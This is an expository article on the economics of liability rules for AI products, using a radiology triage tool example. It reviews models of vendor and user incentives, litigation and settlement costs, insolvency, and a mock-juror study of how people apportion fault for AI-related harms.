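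If consumers can pay for all the harm they cause, the best rule makes them liable for all of it. They then use the product carefully, and they buy the right amount because the price plus their expected liability equals the product's full cost to society. They are also willing to pay for safety features that are worth their cost, so manufacturers make the product as safe as it should be even though they never pay damages.

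If consumers cannot pay in full for the harm they cause, they take too little care, buy too much and demand too little safety. Hay and Spier propose "residual-manufacturer liability", under which the consumer pays as much as possible and the manufacturer pays the rest. They show that no other strict liability rule does better when consumers are alike.

Suppose the users of the triage tool are small clinics that can pay only $400,000 towards each $1 million injury. If only the clinics are liable, the fix saves them $2 million, which is less than it costs, so they will not pay enough for it. Under Hay and Spier's rule, the vendor owes the other $600,000 per injury. The fix then saves the vendor $3 million, so the vendor makes it even if it cannot raise the tool's price. The clinics still take too little care themselves, because they bear only 40% of the harm.

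The rule works less well when some users are more dangerous than others. Suppose half of all scans are done in careful clinics, where the tool causes $40 of harm per scan, and half in careless ones, where it causes $160. The tool is worth $80 per scan to the careful clinics and $200 to the careless ones. None of the clinics can pay damages, and the vendor cannot tell which ones are careful.

If the vendor pays for all the harm, it must charge at least $100 a scan to cover the average harm. The careful clinics then stop using the tool, although each of their scans was worth $40 more than the harm it caused. With only careless clinics left, the price rises to at least $160, and those clinics keep buying. Leaving aside the effect on the vendor's own precautions, society would have been better off if the vendor had owed nothing. Hay and Spier find the reverse when the dangerous users are more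 sensitive to price, because a higher price mainly drives those users away.

Hay and Spier's results assume that buyers can see how safe a product is before they buy it. That may be the hardest of the conditions to meet for AI.

### Buyers who cannot see how accurate the tool is

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a developer that sells an AI system to an expert such as a physician, lawyer or architect. The expert chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may injure a third party, and the AI recommends one of them. Sometimes the AI hallucinates, giving a plausible answer that has no sound basis and is right only by chance. The expert can pay to check for hallucinations and will catch some of them. The developer can spend money to make hallucinations rarer, but the expert cannot see how much it has spent.

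When the expert bears the whole loss, they check the AI's answers when it is worthwhile and take only risks that are worth taking. The developer, however, spends nothing on accuracy. Buyers cannot see improvements in accuracy, so greater accuracy does not raise the price, and the developer owes no damages that it would reduce.

When the developer bears the loss, it invests in accuracy, but the expert has less reason to check. De Chiara and colleagues also find that the developer still invests less than would be best, because it considers the damages it avoids but ignores how the expert directly benefits from a more accurate answer.

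The same thing happens to the triage tool if hospitals cannot verify the fix. At a 33% share, the vendor skips the fix, and the hospitals can work this out and pay only what an unfixed tool is worth. At a 60% share, the fix saves the vendor $3 million, so the vendor makes it, and the hospitals can work that out too. They then pay more for the tool, but only because the law gave the vendor its own reason to make the fix, so the price reflects the split and does not cancel it.

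For one of their graphs, De Chiara and colleagues assume that the risky option earns the expert 4, but 30% of the time it does harm of 20 and the expert also loses 4 in reputation. Checking costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. With these figures, their formulas imply that an expert who bears the loss will not act on the AI if less than about 14% of its answers have a sound basis. Between 14% and 89%, the expert checks a favourable answer before relying on it. Above 89%, the expert relies on it without checking. If the developer bears the loss, the expert relies on every favourable answer without checking, however unreliable the AI is.

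The better rule therefore depends on how good the technology already is. With the same figures, the expert should bear the loss when the AI's answers have a sound basis between about 14% and 65% of the time, because the expert's checking does more good than the developer's investment would. Above 65%, the developer should bear it. De Chiara and colleagues prove that there is always a level of accuracy above which it is better to make the developer liable.

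Human checking can also weaken the developer's incentive to prevent errors. If the expert catches 80% of hallucinations, preventing one saves the developer, on average, only a fifth as much in damages as it would if the expert caught none. A hospital that gets better at catching the tool's errors could therefore end up with a less accurate tool.

Sharing the loss does not remove the conflict, because a larger share for the expert encourages the expert to check but discourages the developer from investing in the AI. A smaller share does the opposite. De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule that makes the developer liable if the expert checked the AI's answer, and the expert liable otherwise. Under this rule, experts check too much, sometimes only to pass on the liability. Once the AI is accurate enough that the expert stops checking, the developer owes nothing and has no reason to improve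 it further.

If everyone could see how accurate the AI was, these problems would disappear. The expert would pay more for a better system, and making the expert fully liable would produce the right amount of both checking and investment.

### Reputation in place of liability

A hospital can lose patients and referrals after injuries even if it never pays damages. Suppose nobody were liable for missed bleeds, but each one cost the hospital $600,000 in lost business. The fix would then be worth $3 million a year to the hospitals. If they could verify the fix, they would pay enough for the vendor to make it.

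If hospitals could not verify the tool's accuracy, their reputation would not make the vendor more careful. De Chiara and colleagues find that without any liability, only concern for reputation restrains the expert, and the developer invests nothing in accuracy. A stronger concern for reputation can even reduce investment, because an expert with more to lose will use the AI only if it is very accurate, and the developer will not try to reach that standard if doing so costs too much.

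The developer has no reputation to protect in this model because the game ends after a single sale. A real vendor sells to the same hospitals year after year and could lose them after a series of missed bleeds. That risk gives it a reason to be careful even without liability, but only if hospitals can tell that the tool was at fault. When a radiologist has signed every report, hospitals may blame the radiologist instead.

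### Buyers who misjudge the tool

Buyers may misjudge a tool even when they have information about it. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a single manufacturer that chooses the accuracy and price of an AI system and sells it to a user who overestimates its accuracy. The AI predicts, for example, whether a patient has a disease, and the user then decides how much effort to put into judging whether treatment would help.

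If the user judges the AI's accuracy correctly, making the user fully liable leads to the right accuracy and effort. Users who overrate the AI put in too little effort, and the effect of their overrating on accuracy depends on how they perceive improvements.

Suppose hospitals believe the triage tool causes six injuries a year without the fix and four with it, when the true figures are ten and five. If the hospitals bear the whole loss, they would pay only $2 million for the fix, so the vendor skips it. If the vendor bears 33% of the loss, the hospitals would pay up to $1.34 million and the vendor would save $1.65 million. The total is $2.99 million, so the vendor makes the fix. Any vendor share above about 17% would be enough.

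The hospitals can also overestimate the fix. If they believe that it cuts injuries from eight to one, they would pay up to $7 million for it. The vendor would then make it even if it cost $6 million, although it prevents only $5 million of harm. Making the vendor bear more than half of the loss would correct this, because the vendor knows the true figures.

These examples leave out how radiologists respond to the tool, and that response makes the effect of vendor liability harder to predict. When the tool becomes more accurate, radiologists rely on it more and put in less effort. A liable vendor pays for some of the resulting mistakes, which gives it a reason to keep the tool less accurate. For this reason, Obidzinski and Oytana find that when users undervalue improvements, making the vendor bear a larger share of losses can raise or lower accuracy.

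They also point out that a monopolist has no reason to correct customers who overestimate the tool's quality, though a competitor might.

An earlier paper by Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, considers AI that does most of a task alone and sometimes needs a person to step in, like a self-driving car. The manufacturer chooses how often the AI can manage without help. The more it can do alone, the less attentive users are, and the more harm they do when they have to step in. "Sophisticated" users know this about themselves, while "naive" users do not and so see less value in a system that spares them from stepping in.

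In their numerical example, a quarter of users are naive. The table shows the three possible levels of autonomy.

| The AI's autonomy | How often the user must step in | Harm each time | Development cost | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Always | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Low | 60% of the time | 20 | 5 | 41 |
| High | 20% of the time | 30 | 25 | 39 |

Stepping in also costs the user 40 each time. High autonomy is best for society, but if users bear all the harm, the manufacturer earns more from low autonomy. If the manufacturer bears all the harm and sells to everyone, it earns 1 from high autonomy and loses 1 on low autonomy, so it chooses high autonomy.

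But the manufacturer does not have to sell to everyone. Naive users will pay at most 32 for the highly autonomous system, while sophisticated users will pay up to 42. By charging 42, the manufacturer raises its profit from 1 to 2 but loses the naive users, who keep doing the whole task themselves.

With the same figures, the manufacturer would earn even more, 5.5, by selling the less autonomous system only to sophisticated users at a price of 26. The total cost to society would then be 44.5, compared with 41 if the manufacturer owed nothing. Making the manufacturer liable could therefore raise the total cost, because it changes which system the manufacturer sells and who buys it.

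When the manufacturer sells only to sophisticated users, the split has no effect on its profit or on how autonomous the AI is, as the price argument predicts. In an extension of the model where all users are sophisticated and choose how attentive to be, the best rule makes the user fully liable.

### Bargaining over the price

Even a well-informed hospital may not pay the vendor for all the benefit it receives. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. The provider first spends money on safety training, then negotiates an access fee with each firm separately. The firms can do more safety training themselves before they compete for customers.

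In the main version, only the firms pay for accidents. In an extension, the law moves part of this cost to the provider without increasing the total. The provider raises its fees to make up for it, and neither its spending on safety nor anyone's profit changes.

But the vendor may spend too little on safety under either rule. It pays for the safety training before it negotiates, so its customers can keep part of the gain without sharing the cost. In our example, the vendor and the hospitals would bargain over the whole $5 million that the fix saves, including the reduction in the vendor's own damages. With a flat subscription fee, the vendor would make the fix only if it had enough bargaining power to keep more than $2.5 million, half of the gain. This is true whether the law puts none, 33%, or all of the loss on the vendor.

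The provider invests less when it charges by usage than when it charges a flat subscription. The firms would be better off as a group if they paid the provider to invest more, but they do not because each negotiates alone.

Creating new liability has a different effect from moving existing liability. If the law makes the provider pay for harm that nobody paid for before, the provider has more to gain from preventing accidents. But penalties for accidents that no amount of training could prevent reduce everyone's profits, which makes spending on safety less worthwhile. A minimum safety standard also increases investment in safety, although a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market.

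### Why the models disagree

None of these models measures how real vendors behave. Chopard and Musy wrote in 2022 that the data needed to study AI and liability in health care did not yet exist. The models' conclusions differ because they rest on different assumptions about what the buyer knows and whether the user's care can change.

| Model | Can buyers judge how safe the tool is? | Can users change how careful they are? | Who should bear the loss? |
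|---|---|---|---|
| Hay and Spier | Yes | Yes | The user, with the manufacturer covering what the user cannot pay |
| De Chiara and colleagues | No | Yes | The user or the developer, depending on how accurate the AI already is |
| Obidzinski and Oytana on overrating | No, they overrate it | Yes | The user, or sometimes both |
| Obidzinski and Oytana on inattention | Only some of them | Not in the main model | Depends on the price and who buys |
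| Chopard and Musy | Yes | No | Makes no difference |
| *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* | Yes | Yes, but the fee negotiation covers it | Makes no difference |

The first column explains most of the disagreement about vendors. If buyers can judge safety and pay damages, the price gives the vendor a reason to be careful even when the vendor owes nothing. If buyers cannot do both, the vendor's share of the loss affects its incentive to be careful.

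The second column shows why several models put the loss on the user even when the price works well. A safer tool sells for more, so the price can pass the hospital's losses back to the vendor. But when the vendor bears the losses, the price does not easily make hospitals careful. A vendor that paid for every missed bleed could add $67 to the price of each scan, but a hospital would pay that $67 whether or not its radiologists were careful. The vendor would have to observe how carefully they read the scans and charge careless hospitals more. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* avoids this problem by letting the provider and each firm agree on the firm's safety spending when they set the fee.

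In *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions*, Chopard and Musy (2025) drop their earlier assumption that the physician's care is fixed. They compare strict liability, negligence and mixtures of the two when both the AI producer and the user can take precautions.

Hidden behaviour remains a problem even when there is no professional user. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* considers an AI system that acts as the doctor, where the hidden behaviour is whether the patient follows its advice. Strong liability for the AI's errors gives the right incentives if the medical record can separate those errors from the patient's failure to follow instructions and from the natural course of the disease. Otherwise, the payment that makes the AI's provider more careful also compensates patients who ignored the advice.

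## Litigation costs, settlement and defendants who cannot pay

In the models so far, every patient with a valid claim sues, wins and collects. A real vendor pays only if a patient makes a claim, the claim reaches the vendor, someone proves that the vendor is liable, a jury gives it a share of the fault, and it has the money. For an injury that costs *A* dollars, the vendor's expected payment is

*A* × *c* × *r* × *w* × *s* × *f* + *c* × *r* × *d*

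- *c* is the chance that the injured patient makes a claim
- *r* is the chance that the claim reaches the vendor, through the patient or through another defendant
- *w* is the chance that the claim against the vendor succeeds
- *s* is the vendor's fault share
- *f* is the fraction of its debt that the vendor can pay
- *d* is what the vendor spends on defending one claim

The fix to the triage tool costs $2.5 million a year and prevents five injuries of $1 million each. Suppose that only a quarter of injuries lead to a claim against the vendor, and ignore its legal costs for now. Under strict liability with a 33% share, the fix saves the vendor about $0.41 million a year instead of $1.65 million. Under negligence, if the hospitals are careless too, the vendor's expected damages for skipping the fix fall from $3.3 million to about $0.83 million, so it now skips the fix. If the hospitals are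 careful, the vendor alone owes for all ten injuries, but its expected damages still fall from $10 million to $2.5 million, exactly the cost of the fix.

Small reductions at each step compound. If a strictly liable vendor had a 100% share and each of the other four factors were 80%, the fix would save it only $2.05 million in damages.

### How many injured patients make a claim

Researchers have measured *c* for medical malpractice by matching hospital records with insurers' claims. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) did this for a random sample of 31,429 patients who were in New York hospitals in 1984. Reviewers found that negligence had injured 280 of them, eight of whom filed claims. Weighted to represent the whole state, the claim rate was 1.53% (margin of error 0 to 3.2%). A similar study of 14,700 records from 1992, *Negligent care and malpractice claiming behavior in Utah and Colorado*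 (2000), found that 97% of negligently injured patients did not sue.

Both studies are old, and neither measures how often patients claim against the maker of a faulty device. A more recent RAND survey, covering injuries and illnesses of every kind, screened more than 17,000 American adults and followed up the roughly 3,000 who had a significant injury or illness in 2017. About 26% of them blamed someone else, 7% sought compensation and 2% sued, according to a 2025 review by the law professor Ellen Bublick on the website Jotwell. Low rates are unsurprising because so many illnesses are nobody's fault. An earlier RAND study of accidents alone, *Accidental Injury Compensation in the United States* (Hensler, Marquis and colleagues, 1991), found that 19% of injured people considered a liability claim.

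Our patient is more likely than most to claim, because his injury is severe. In the 2017 survey, 93% of people who had an extremely serious injury or illness and blamed someone else for it sought compensation. In Utah and Colorado, patients who did not sue for negligence were much more likely than those who did to have only a minor disability. But they were also more likely to be poor or over 75, and strokes and brain bleeds are common among the old. For a patient hurt by software, blaming someone may be harder than seeking compensation, because he can hardly blame a triage tool if nobody has told him that it sorted his scan.

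Bublick thinks low average claim rates make tort law look weaker than it is, since lawsuits concentrate on severe injuries in settings where harm recurs. This is a fair point about the triage tool, whose ten injuries a year are all severe. If half of those patients claimed, the vendor's expected damages would be half of what the models assume, a much smaller reduction than the malpractice studies alone would suggest.

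### Why the claim may stop at the hospital

To sue the radiologist, the patient needs an expert to review the scan and testify that a careful radiologist would have seen the bleed. Any experienced radiologist can do that, and the main evidence is in the patient's own medical record.

A design-defect claim against the vendor takes more work. The patient needs a technical expert to show that a better-trained tool was feasible and would probably have flagged this scan. The expert needs the vendor's training data and test results, which the patient's lawyer can get only through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial. The vendor is likely to object that these are trade secrets.

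Patients' lawyers in the US usually work for a percentage of the recovery, so they compare the expense of suing the vendor with what it would add to their fee. Suppose our patient has a 50% chance of winning against the hospital and an independent 20% chance of winning against the vendor. Under joint and several liability, adding the vendor raises his chance of collecting the full $1 million from 50% to 60%. That adds $100,000 to his expected recovery before fees, and $35,000 to the expected fee of a lawyer who takes 35%. Under several liability, the vendor's 33% share adds $66,000 to the expected recovery, of which the lawyer gets about $23,000. A lawyer who has to pay for a machine-learning expert and months of discovery may well decide not to sue the vendor.

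The clearer the radiologist's mistake, the less the patient gains by suing the vendor as well as the hospital. If he has a 90% chance of winning against the hospital, adding the vendor under joint and several liability raises his chance of recovering damages only to 92%. Joint and several liability, the rule that best protects the patient, therefore gives him little reason to sue the vendor and leaves that to the hospital.

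The hospital can sometimes bring the vendor into the same lawsuit as a third-party defendant. Kornhauser and Revesz note that where the rules do not allow this, the hospital has to file a separate action for contribution after it has lost. Even where the rules do allow it, a hospital that argues the tool was defective may have to explain why it kept using the tool.

In the 2017 survey, 53% of people who contacted a lawyer were refused by one, usually because the suit would cost too much or was unlikely to succeed. In the 1991 study, the rate was less than half that.

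### What claims cost to fight, and how often the right side wins

The best evidence on *w* and *d* again comes from malpractice. *Claims, errors, and compensation payments in medical malpractice litigation* (Studdert, Mello, Gawande and colleagues, 2006) reports a review by trained physicians of 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. Patients received compensation in 73% of the claims where the reviewers found an injury due to error, and in 28% of those where they found an injury but no error. The average payment was also smaller in claims without an error, at $313,205 against $521,560 in claims with one.

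Mistakes in both directions weaken a vendor's incentive to take care, because they reduce the amount it saves by being careful. Suppose courts judged AI vendors as accurately as this system judged doctors, every claim reached the vendor, and the hospitals were careless. A vendor that skipped the fix would pay 73% of $3.3 million, or about $2.4 million. A vendor that adopted it would still pay 28% of its share of the losses from the five remaining injuries, or about $0.46 million. The fix would save the vendor about $1.95 million, which is less than the fix costs. If courts made no mistakes, it would save the vendor $3.3 million.

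Studdert and colleagues put the overhead at 54 cents for every dollar of compensation. According to a passage quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, this includes an assumed standard fee of 35% for the patient's lawyer, which leaves about 19 cents for defence costs. The MPL Association (2018), a trade body for malpractice insurers, reports 55 cents, but its figure covers only what insurers spent on defending and settling claims.

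The most detailed split for product claims comes from asbestos litigation. Of each dollar spent on it up to 2002, 42 cents went to claimants, 31 cents to defence costs, and 27 cents to the claimants' lawyers and related costs, according to Claims Journal's *Rand Study* (2005). The table puts the three on the same basis. A "dollar paid out" is a dollar that defendants pay to claimants, before the claimants' lawyers take their fee.

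| Source | Defence costs per dollar paid out | Claimants' legal costs per dollar paid out | Share of all spending that claimants kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studdert and colleagues, malpractice | 19 cents | 35 cents | 55% |
| MPL Association, malpractice | 55 cents | Not counted | Not counted |
| Claims Journal, asbestos | 45 cents | 39 cents | 42% |

The two malpractice figures differ partly because 74% of the claims counted by the insurers' trade body ended with no payment, against a little under half in the 2006 sample. The unpaid claims still cost $41,209 each to defend. Asbestos litigation is an imperfect guide to software, since it involved more than 730,000 claimants and went on for decades.

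Broader figures are harder to use. The Institute for Legal Reform, an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce that campaigns against litigation, estimates in *Costs and Compensation of the U.S. Tort System* that 57% of US tort costs in 2016 went to plaintiffs. Across US liability insurance, defence spending fell from 20.3% of losses in 2014 to 15.2% in 2024, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers spending less on liability claims defense*, but that total combines malpractice with workers' compensation and surety bonds. AM Best's *Insurers' Defense-Related Loss Costs Rising* (2021) identifies unusually high defence costs in malpractice and product liability. It attributes them to expert witnesses and medical records in malpractice, and to long fights over recalls in product liability.

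A vendor's own legal bills also give it a reason to prevent injuries. The MPL Association puts the average cost of defending a malpractice lawsuit through to a verdict at $157,524, so $150,000 is a plausible figure for a claim against the vendor. If half of the injured patients claim, a quarter of those claims reach the vendor, half of those succeed, and the vendor's share is 33%, then the fix saves the vendor about $103,000 a year in damages and $94,000 in defence costs. When a vendor pays damages for few injuries, and only a third of the loss in those cases, legal bills can deter it almost as much as damages do. The combined saving is still less than a tenth of what the fix costs.

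### Settling with one defendant

The MPL Association found that only 7% of malpractice lawsuits ended in a verdict, and doctors won 89% of those. So what a vendor pays depends heavily on settlements, and on what happens to its share when the patient settles with somebody else.

Suppose the patient settles with the vendor for $100,000, then wins $1 million at trial against the hospital in a state with joint and several liability. The court has to give the hospital some credit for the settlement, known as a set-off. The U.S. Supreme Court's *McDermott, Inc. v. AmClyde* (1994), a maritime case, sets out three versions from the American Law Institute, which drafts influential summaries of US law. The first two are pro tanto set-offs, which reduce the award by the amount of the settlement. They differ in whether the hospital can then claim contribution from the vendor. The third, a proportionate-share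 set-off, reduces the award by the vendor's share of fault, whatever the vendor paid.

| Set-off rule | Vendor pays | Hospital pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro tanto, with contribution | $330,000 | $670,000 | $1 million |
| Pro tanto, no contribution | $100,000 | $900,000 | $1 million |
| Proportionate share | $100,000 | $670,000 | $770,000 |

If the hospital can still claim contribution from a vendor that settles early, the vendor gains nothing by settling, because it ends up paying its full share anyway. If the hospital cannot, the vendor can settle for less than its share and leave the hospital to pay the difference. Under the pro tanto rule, a patient who is confident of collecting the rest from the hospital has little reason to hold out for more from the vendor. Under the proportionate-share rule, he loses the difference if he settles for less than the vendor's share,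 so he will bargain harder. Rauterberg's *Fair Settlements in Multidefendant Torts* reports that the pro tanto rule is nevertheless the most common and that only a minority of states use proportionate shares.

Courts sometimes hold a "good faith" hearing on whether a settlement is too low, to protect the defendant who has not settled. If an AI vendor settles, the judge would have to estimate its share of the liability before trial, when the evidence about how it trained and tested the tool may still be in its own files. A hospital that objects to the vendor's $100,000 settlement would have trouble showing that the right figure was $330,000.

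If the hospital settles first, its insurer may be unable to recover an overpayment from the vendor. Suppose the insurer pays $800,000, which is $130,000 more than the hospital's 67% share, for a release that covers only the hospital. The patient can still sue the vendor, which would owe him $330,000 in a proportionate-share state. If the vendor also had to reimburse the insurer, it would pay $460,000 for a 33% share. Most states prevent this double payment by refusing contribution to a party whose settlement leaves the other wrongdoer's liability open. But the refusal applies even if the patient never sues the vendor. The vendor then pays nothing, and the insurer cannot recover the extra $130,000.

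A generous settlement by the hospital also makes the vendor less attractive to sue. Under a pro tanto rule, the patient who has received $800,000 can collect at most another $200,000. With a 20% chance of success, that claim is worth $40,000 on average, of which $14,000 would go to his lawyer.

In California, defendants are jointly liable only for economic losses. Advocate's *Pretrial settlements and their impact on your verdict* explains that only the part of a settlement that corresponds to economic losses reduces the award. If $600,000 of our patient's loss is economic and the hospital settles for $500,000, then $300,000 of the settlement is deducted from the economic part. The vendor owes the remaining $300,000 plus 33% of the $400,000 for pain and suffering, or $432,000. That is $102,000 more than its share of the whole loss, unless it can get contribution from the hospital. The set-off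 stands even if the jury later finds that the settling party was not at fault.

### Whether joint liability makes settlement harder

Kornhauser and Revesz (1994), in *Multidefendant Settlements*, showed that joint and several liability can encourage or discourage settlement, depending on whether the defendants tend to win or lose together. In their example, a plaintiff has a $100 claim against two equally responsible defendants, which we can call the vendor and the hospital, with a 50% chance of winning against each and no legal costs.

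If the two outcomes are independent, a trial against both defendants is worth $75 to the patient, so he could offer to settle with each for $37.50. But once the hospital accepts, the pro tanto set-off cuts the vendor's exposure to $62.50. With a 50% chance of losing, the vendor has an expected loss of $31.25, so it refuses to pay $37.50. The patient would end up with $68.75 on average, less than he expects from a trial against both, so he does not make the offers. The deal fails because part of the hospital's payment benefits the vendor. Under several liability, a settlement with the hospital does not reduce what the vendor owes, and any legal costs, however small, are enough to make the parties settle.

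If the defendants always win or lose together, a trial is worth only $50 to the patient, who settles with both. One pays $25. The other then faces an even chance of losing $75, so it agrees to pay $37.50. The patient collects $62.50 in total.

In a missed-bleed case, the outcomes for the radiologist and the AI vendor are partly linked. If the main dispute is whether earlier treatment would have saved the patient, both win or lose on the same evidence. But whether the radiologist was careless and whether the tool was defective are separate issues, and a jury could easily find against one defendant and not the other.

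Klerman (1996), in *Settling Multidefendant Lawsuits*, found that the obstacle shrinks or disappears if the set-off applies only when the settling defendant was in fact liable, which is the law in several states. In the example with independent outcomes, the vendor would then pay $62.50 a quarter of the time and the full $100 another quarter of the time, for an expected loss of about $40.60. Both the vendor and the hospital would therefore accept an offer of $37.50. California applies the set-off whether or not the settling defendant was liable.

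The only test on real cases is *Incentives to Settle Under Joint and Several Liability* (Chang and Sigman, 1999), which extended the model to many defendants and applied it to lawsuits under Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. Chang and Sigman found that joint and several liability did not discourage settlement and may have encouraged it.

### When joint and several liability overcharges the vendor

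Joint and several liability raises expected payments most for the party with the smaller share. Suppose our patient has a 50% chance of winning against the hospital and, independently, a 50% chance of winning against the vendor, and both can pay. Under several liability, the vendor's expected payment on the $1 million claim is half of $330,000, or $165,000. Under joint and several liability, the vendor has a 25% chance of paying $330,000 because both lose, and a 25% chance of paying the whole $1 million because it alone loses. Its expected payment is therefore $332,500, about twice as much. The hospital's rises by about a quarter, from $335,000 to $417,500.

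Kornhauser and Revesz point out that whether this overcharges the vendor depends on why the patient's chance is only 50%. If the vendor was at fault but the fault is hard to prove, the vendor pays on average only half of what it should under several liability, and the joint rule brings its expected payment to almost exactly $330,000. If nobody can be sure that the vendor did anything wrong, the joint rule makes it pay for harm it may not have caused. The first explanation will often be the better one for AI products, because the vendor holds so much of the evidence.

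Settlement can cut the link between fault and payment altogether. Kornhauser and Revesz consider a patient who makes take-it-or-leave-it offers when legal costs are high enough for everyone to settle. With a pro tanto set-off, each defendant's settlement is

(*w* × *A* + *d*) ÷ (1 + *w*)

The formula does not include the fault share *s*. With a 50% chance of success and $50,000 in defence costs, the hospital and the vendor each pay about $367,000. Under several liability, the vendor would have settled for up to $215,000 and the hospital for up to $385,000. Rauterberg also finds that the pro tanto rule makes each defendant's expected payment unrelated to the harm it caused, and that the proportionate-share rule does not have this defect.

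A vendor that tested its tool better and so cut its share of the fault from 33% to 10% would therefore pay the same $367,000 for each injury that still occurred. The sliding share that Golding recommends loses its effect if cases settle this way. The vendor would still benefit from fewer injuries and a weaker case against it.

Defendants who expect to pay more do not necessarily take more care. Kahan (1996), in *The Incentive Effects of Settlements Under Joint and Several Liability*, studied cases in which the defendants win or lose together and courts use the pro tanto rule. In these cases, settlement raises the damages that defendants expect to pay, but it can either strengthen or weaken their incentive to take care, depending on what makes their liability uncertain and how careful they would otherwise have been. For example, a vendor that expects to pay $400,000 if it is careful and $600,000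 if it is not saves $200,000 by being careful. It has less reason to take care than a vendor that expects to pay nothing if it is careful and $300,000 if it is not.

### When one side cannot pay

Under strict liability, joint and several liability and several liability create different incentives once one side runs out of money, and which rule is better depends on how much money the other side has.

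Suppose the vendor has no assets. The hospitals could still prevent the five injuries by paying $4 million a year for a second radiologist. Under several liability they bear 67% of the losses, so prevention would save them only $3.35 million and they do not hire the radiologist. Under joint and several liability they bear all the losses, so prevention would save them $5 million and they do. The vendor's fix would prevent the same injuries for $1.5 million less, but the vendor will not make it because it has no assets to lose.

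Suppose instead that the tool's users are small clinics that can pay nothing. Under joint and several liability, the vendor owes $10 million a year without the fix and $5 million with it. Under several liability, it owes $3.3 million without the fix and $1.65 million with it. The table shows whether the vendor adopts the $2.5 million fix, and whether it would adopt an equally effective one that cost $1.5 million. The vendor pays for both the fix and the damages out of its assets.

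| Vendor's assets | $2.5 million fix, several | $2.5 million fix, joint and several | $1.5 million fix, several | $1.5 million fix, joint and several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | No | No | No | No |
| $5 million | No | No | Yes | No |
| $20 million | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the vendor has $20 million, it can pay whatever it owes, so joint and several liability is at least as good as several liability and sometimes better. If it has $5 million, it goes bankrupt under joint and several liability whether or not it makes the cheaper fix, so making the fix saves it nothing. Under several liability, it can pay what it owes, so it has a reason to reduce that amount.

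Kornhauser and Revesz describe a "domino" effect, in which one party's insolvency leads the other to behave as if it were insolvent too. They find it under both negligence and strict liability. The effect depends on the second party knowing that the first cannot pay. If the parties' chances of insolvency are independent, they note, there is no domino effect and the results change.

Under joint and several liability, insolvent clinics also make the courts' mistakes more expensive for vendors. Suppose a vendor has made the fix, but the negligence system wrongly makes careful defendants pay in 28% of claims. The five remaining injuries cost the vendor about $0.46 million a year under several liability and $1.4 million under joint and several liability. Extra testing would not save it that money, because it has already done what the law requires. It can only stop selling to clinics that might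 go under or raise its price, which may drive away careful clinics along with careless ones.

Under joint and several liability, a solvent defendant covers for an insolvent one only if the patient wins against both. In the $100 example with independent outcomes, if the vendor has only $40, its expected payment falls from $37.50 to $20. The hospital's rises only from $37.50 to $40, and the patient's expected recovery drops from $75 to $60. The patient bears $15 of the $17.50 shortfall because he may win only against the vendor. If the vendor has $80, the patient bears the whole shortfall.

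Companies can also choose how many of their assets to expose to liability. Klee and Kornhauser's *Comparisons of the Incentive for Insolvency under Different Legal Regimes* (2007) models firms that produce hazardous waste. In the model, greater potential liability makes firms put fewer assets at risk, though it may also lead them to produce less waste. Under both rules for sharing liability, firms go bankrupt more often and produce more waste than is best for society. An AI vendor could similarly limit the assets it puts at risk by selling its tool through a thinly funded subsidiary or by paying its profits out to its owners.

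Compulsory insurance, which the American Medical Association wants for AI companies, would raise *f* and protect patients from a vendor that cannot pay. It would make the vendor more careful only if, as with the hospitals' insurance, the premium fell when the tool became safer.

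## Experiments on how people divide blame

In a US trial, the jury usually sets the vendor's share of the fault but does not explain its percentages. Researchers therefore ask members of the public to act as mock jurors, who read a short written case, called a vignette, and say who was to blame.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American adults to divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI. They registered their hypotheses before recruiting anyone. Each case has a victim who loses $100,000, a person who used an AI system, and the vendor that built the system, ran it and offered it to the public. Nguyen and colleagues call the vendor the "deployer".

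| Case | What happens | Answers that gave the AI itself some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system to get feedback. The vendor trains the system on the upload, strangers extract long passages, and the author loses a book deal. | 39.6% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website. It deletes a neighbour's business records from the server they share. | 37.1% |
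| Fake kidnapping | A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer's voice. A scammer uses one to trick her husband into paying a ransom, but nobody can show that the vendor's system made that recording. | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man gives a friend a safe AI diet plan and adds his own advice to fast. The friend has a kidney condition and ignores the plan's warning to see a doctor. | 9.5% |

Participants first learned that a party is legally at fault if it failed to take reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened without that failure, and the failure made such harm foreseeable. Each then judged two of the four cases in three rounds. In the first, they divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the vendor, the user and the AI system. In the second, they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and divided the fault again without it. In the third, they learned how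 the law would turn their percentages into money.

Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. Counting each case separately, participants assigned it some fault in 97 of 389 answers.

Participants blamed the AI most often in the two cases where the vendor had contributed to the harm. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the records without asking and put no separate blame on the vendor, saying the vendor was not directly involved. Another gave the AI 35% but remarked that the AI could delete files only if the vendor's settings allowed it. People who saw everyday AI systems as more human-like were hardly more likely to blame the AI (correlations of 0.11 and 0.12).

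### Where the AI's share goes

Three participants gave identical answers about the leaked manuscript in the first round and different ones in the second.

| | Victim | Vendor | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

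The first participant moved all of the AI's 15% to the vendor. The second scaled up the other three shares in proportion, so the vendor took on only 7 of the 15 percentage points. The third gave the vendor 10 points less than before, although there was now more fault to divide.

If liability is several and the victim's own fault reduces his award, the vendor pays $55,000 of a $100,000 loss under the first participant's answer and $30,000 under the third's. Under the third's answer, the victim bears $15,000 more and the user $10,000 more.

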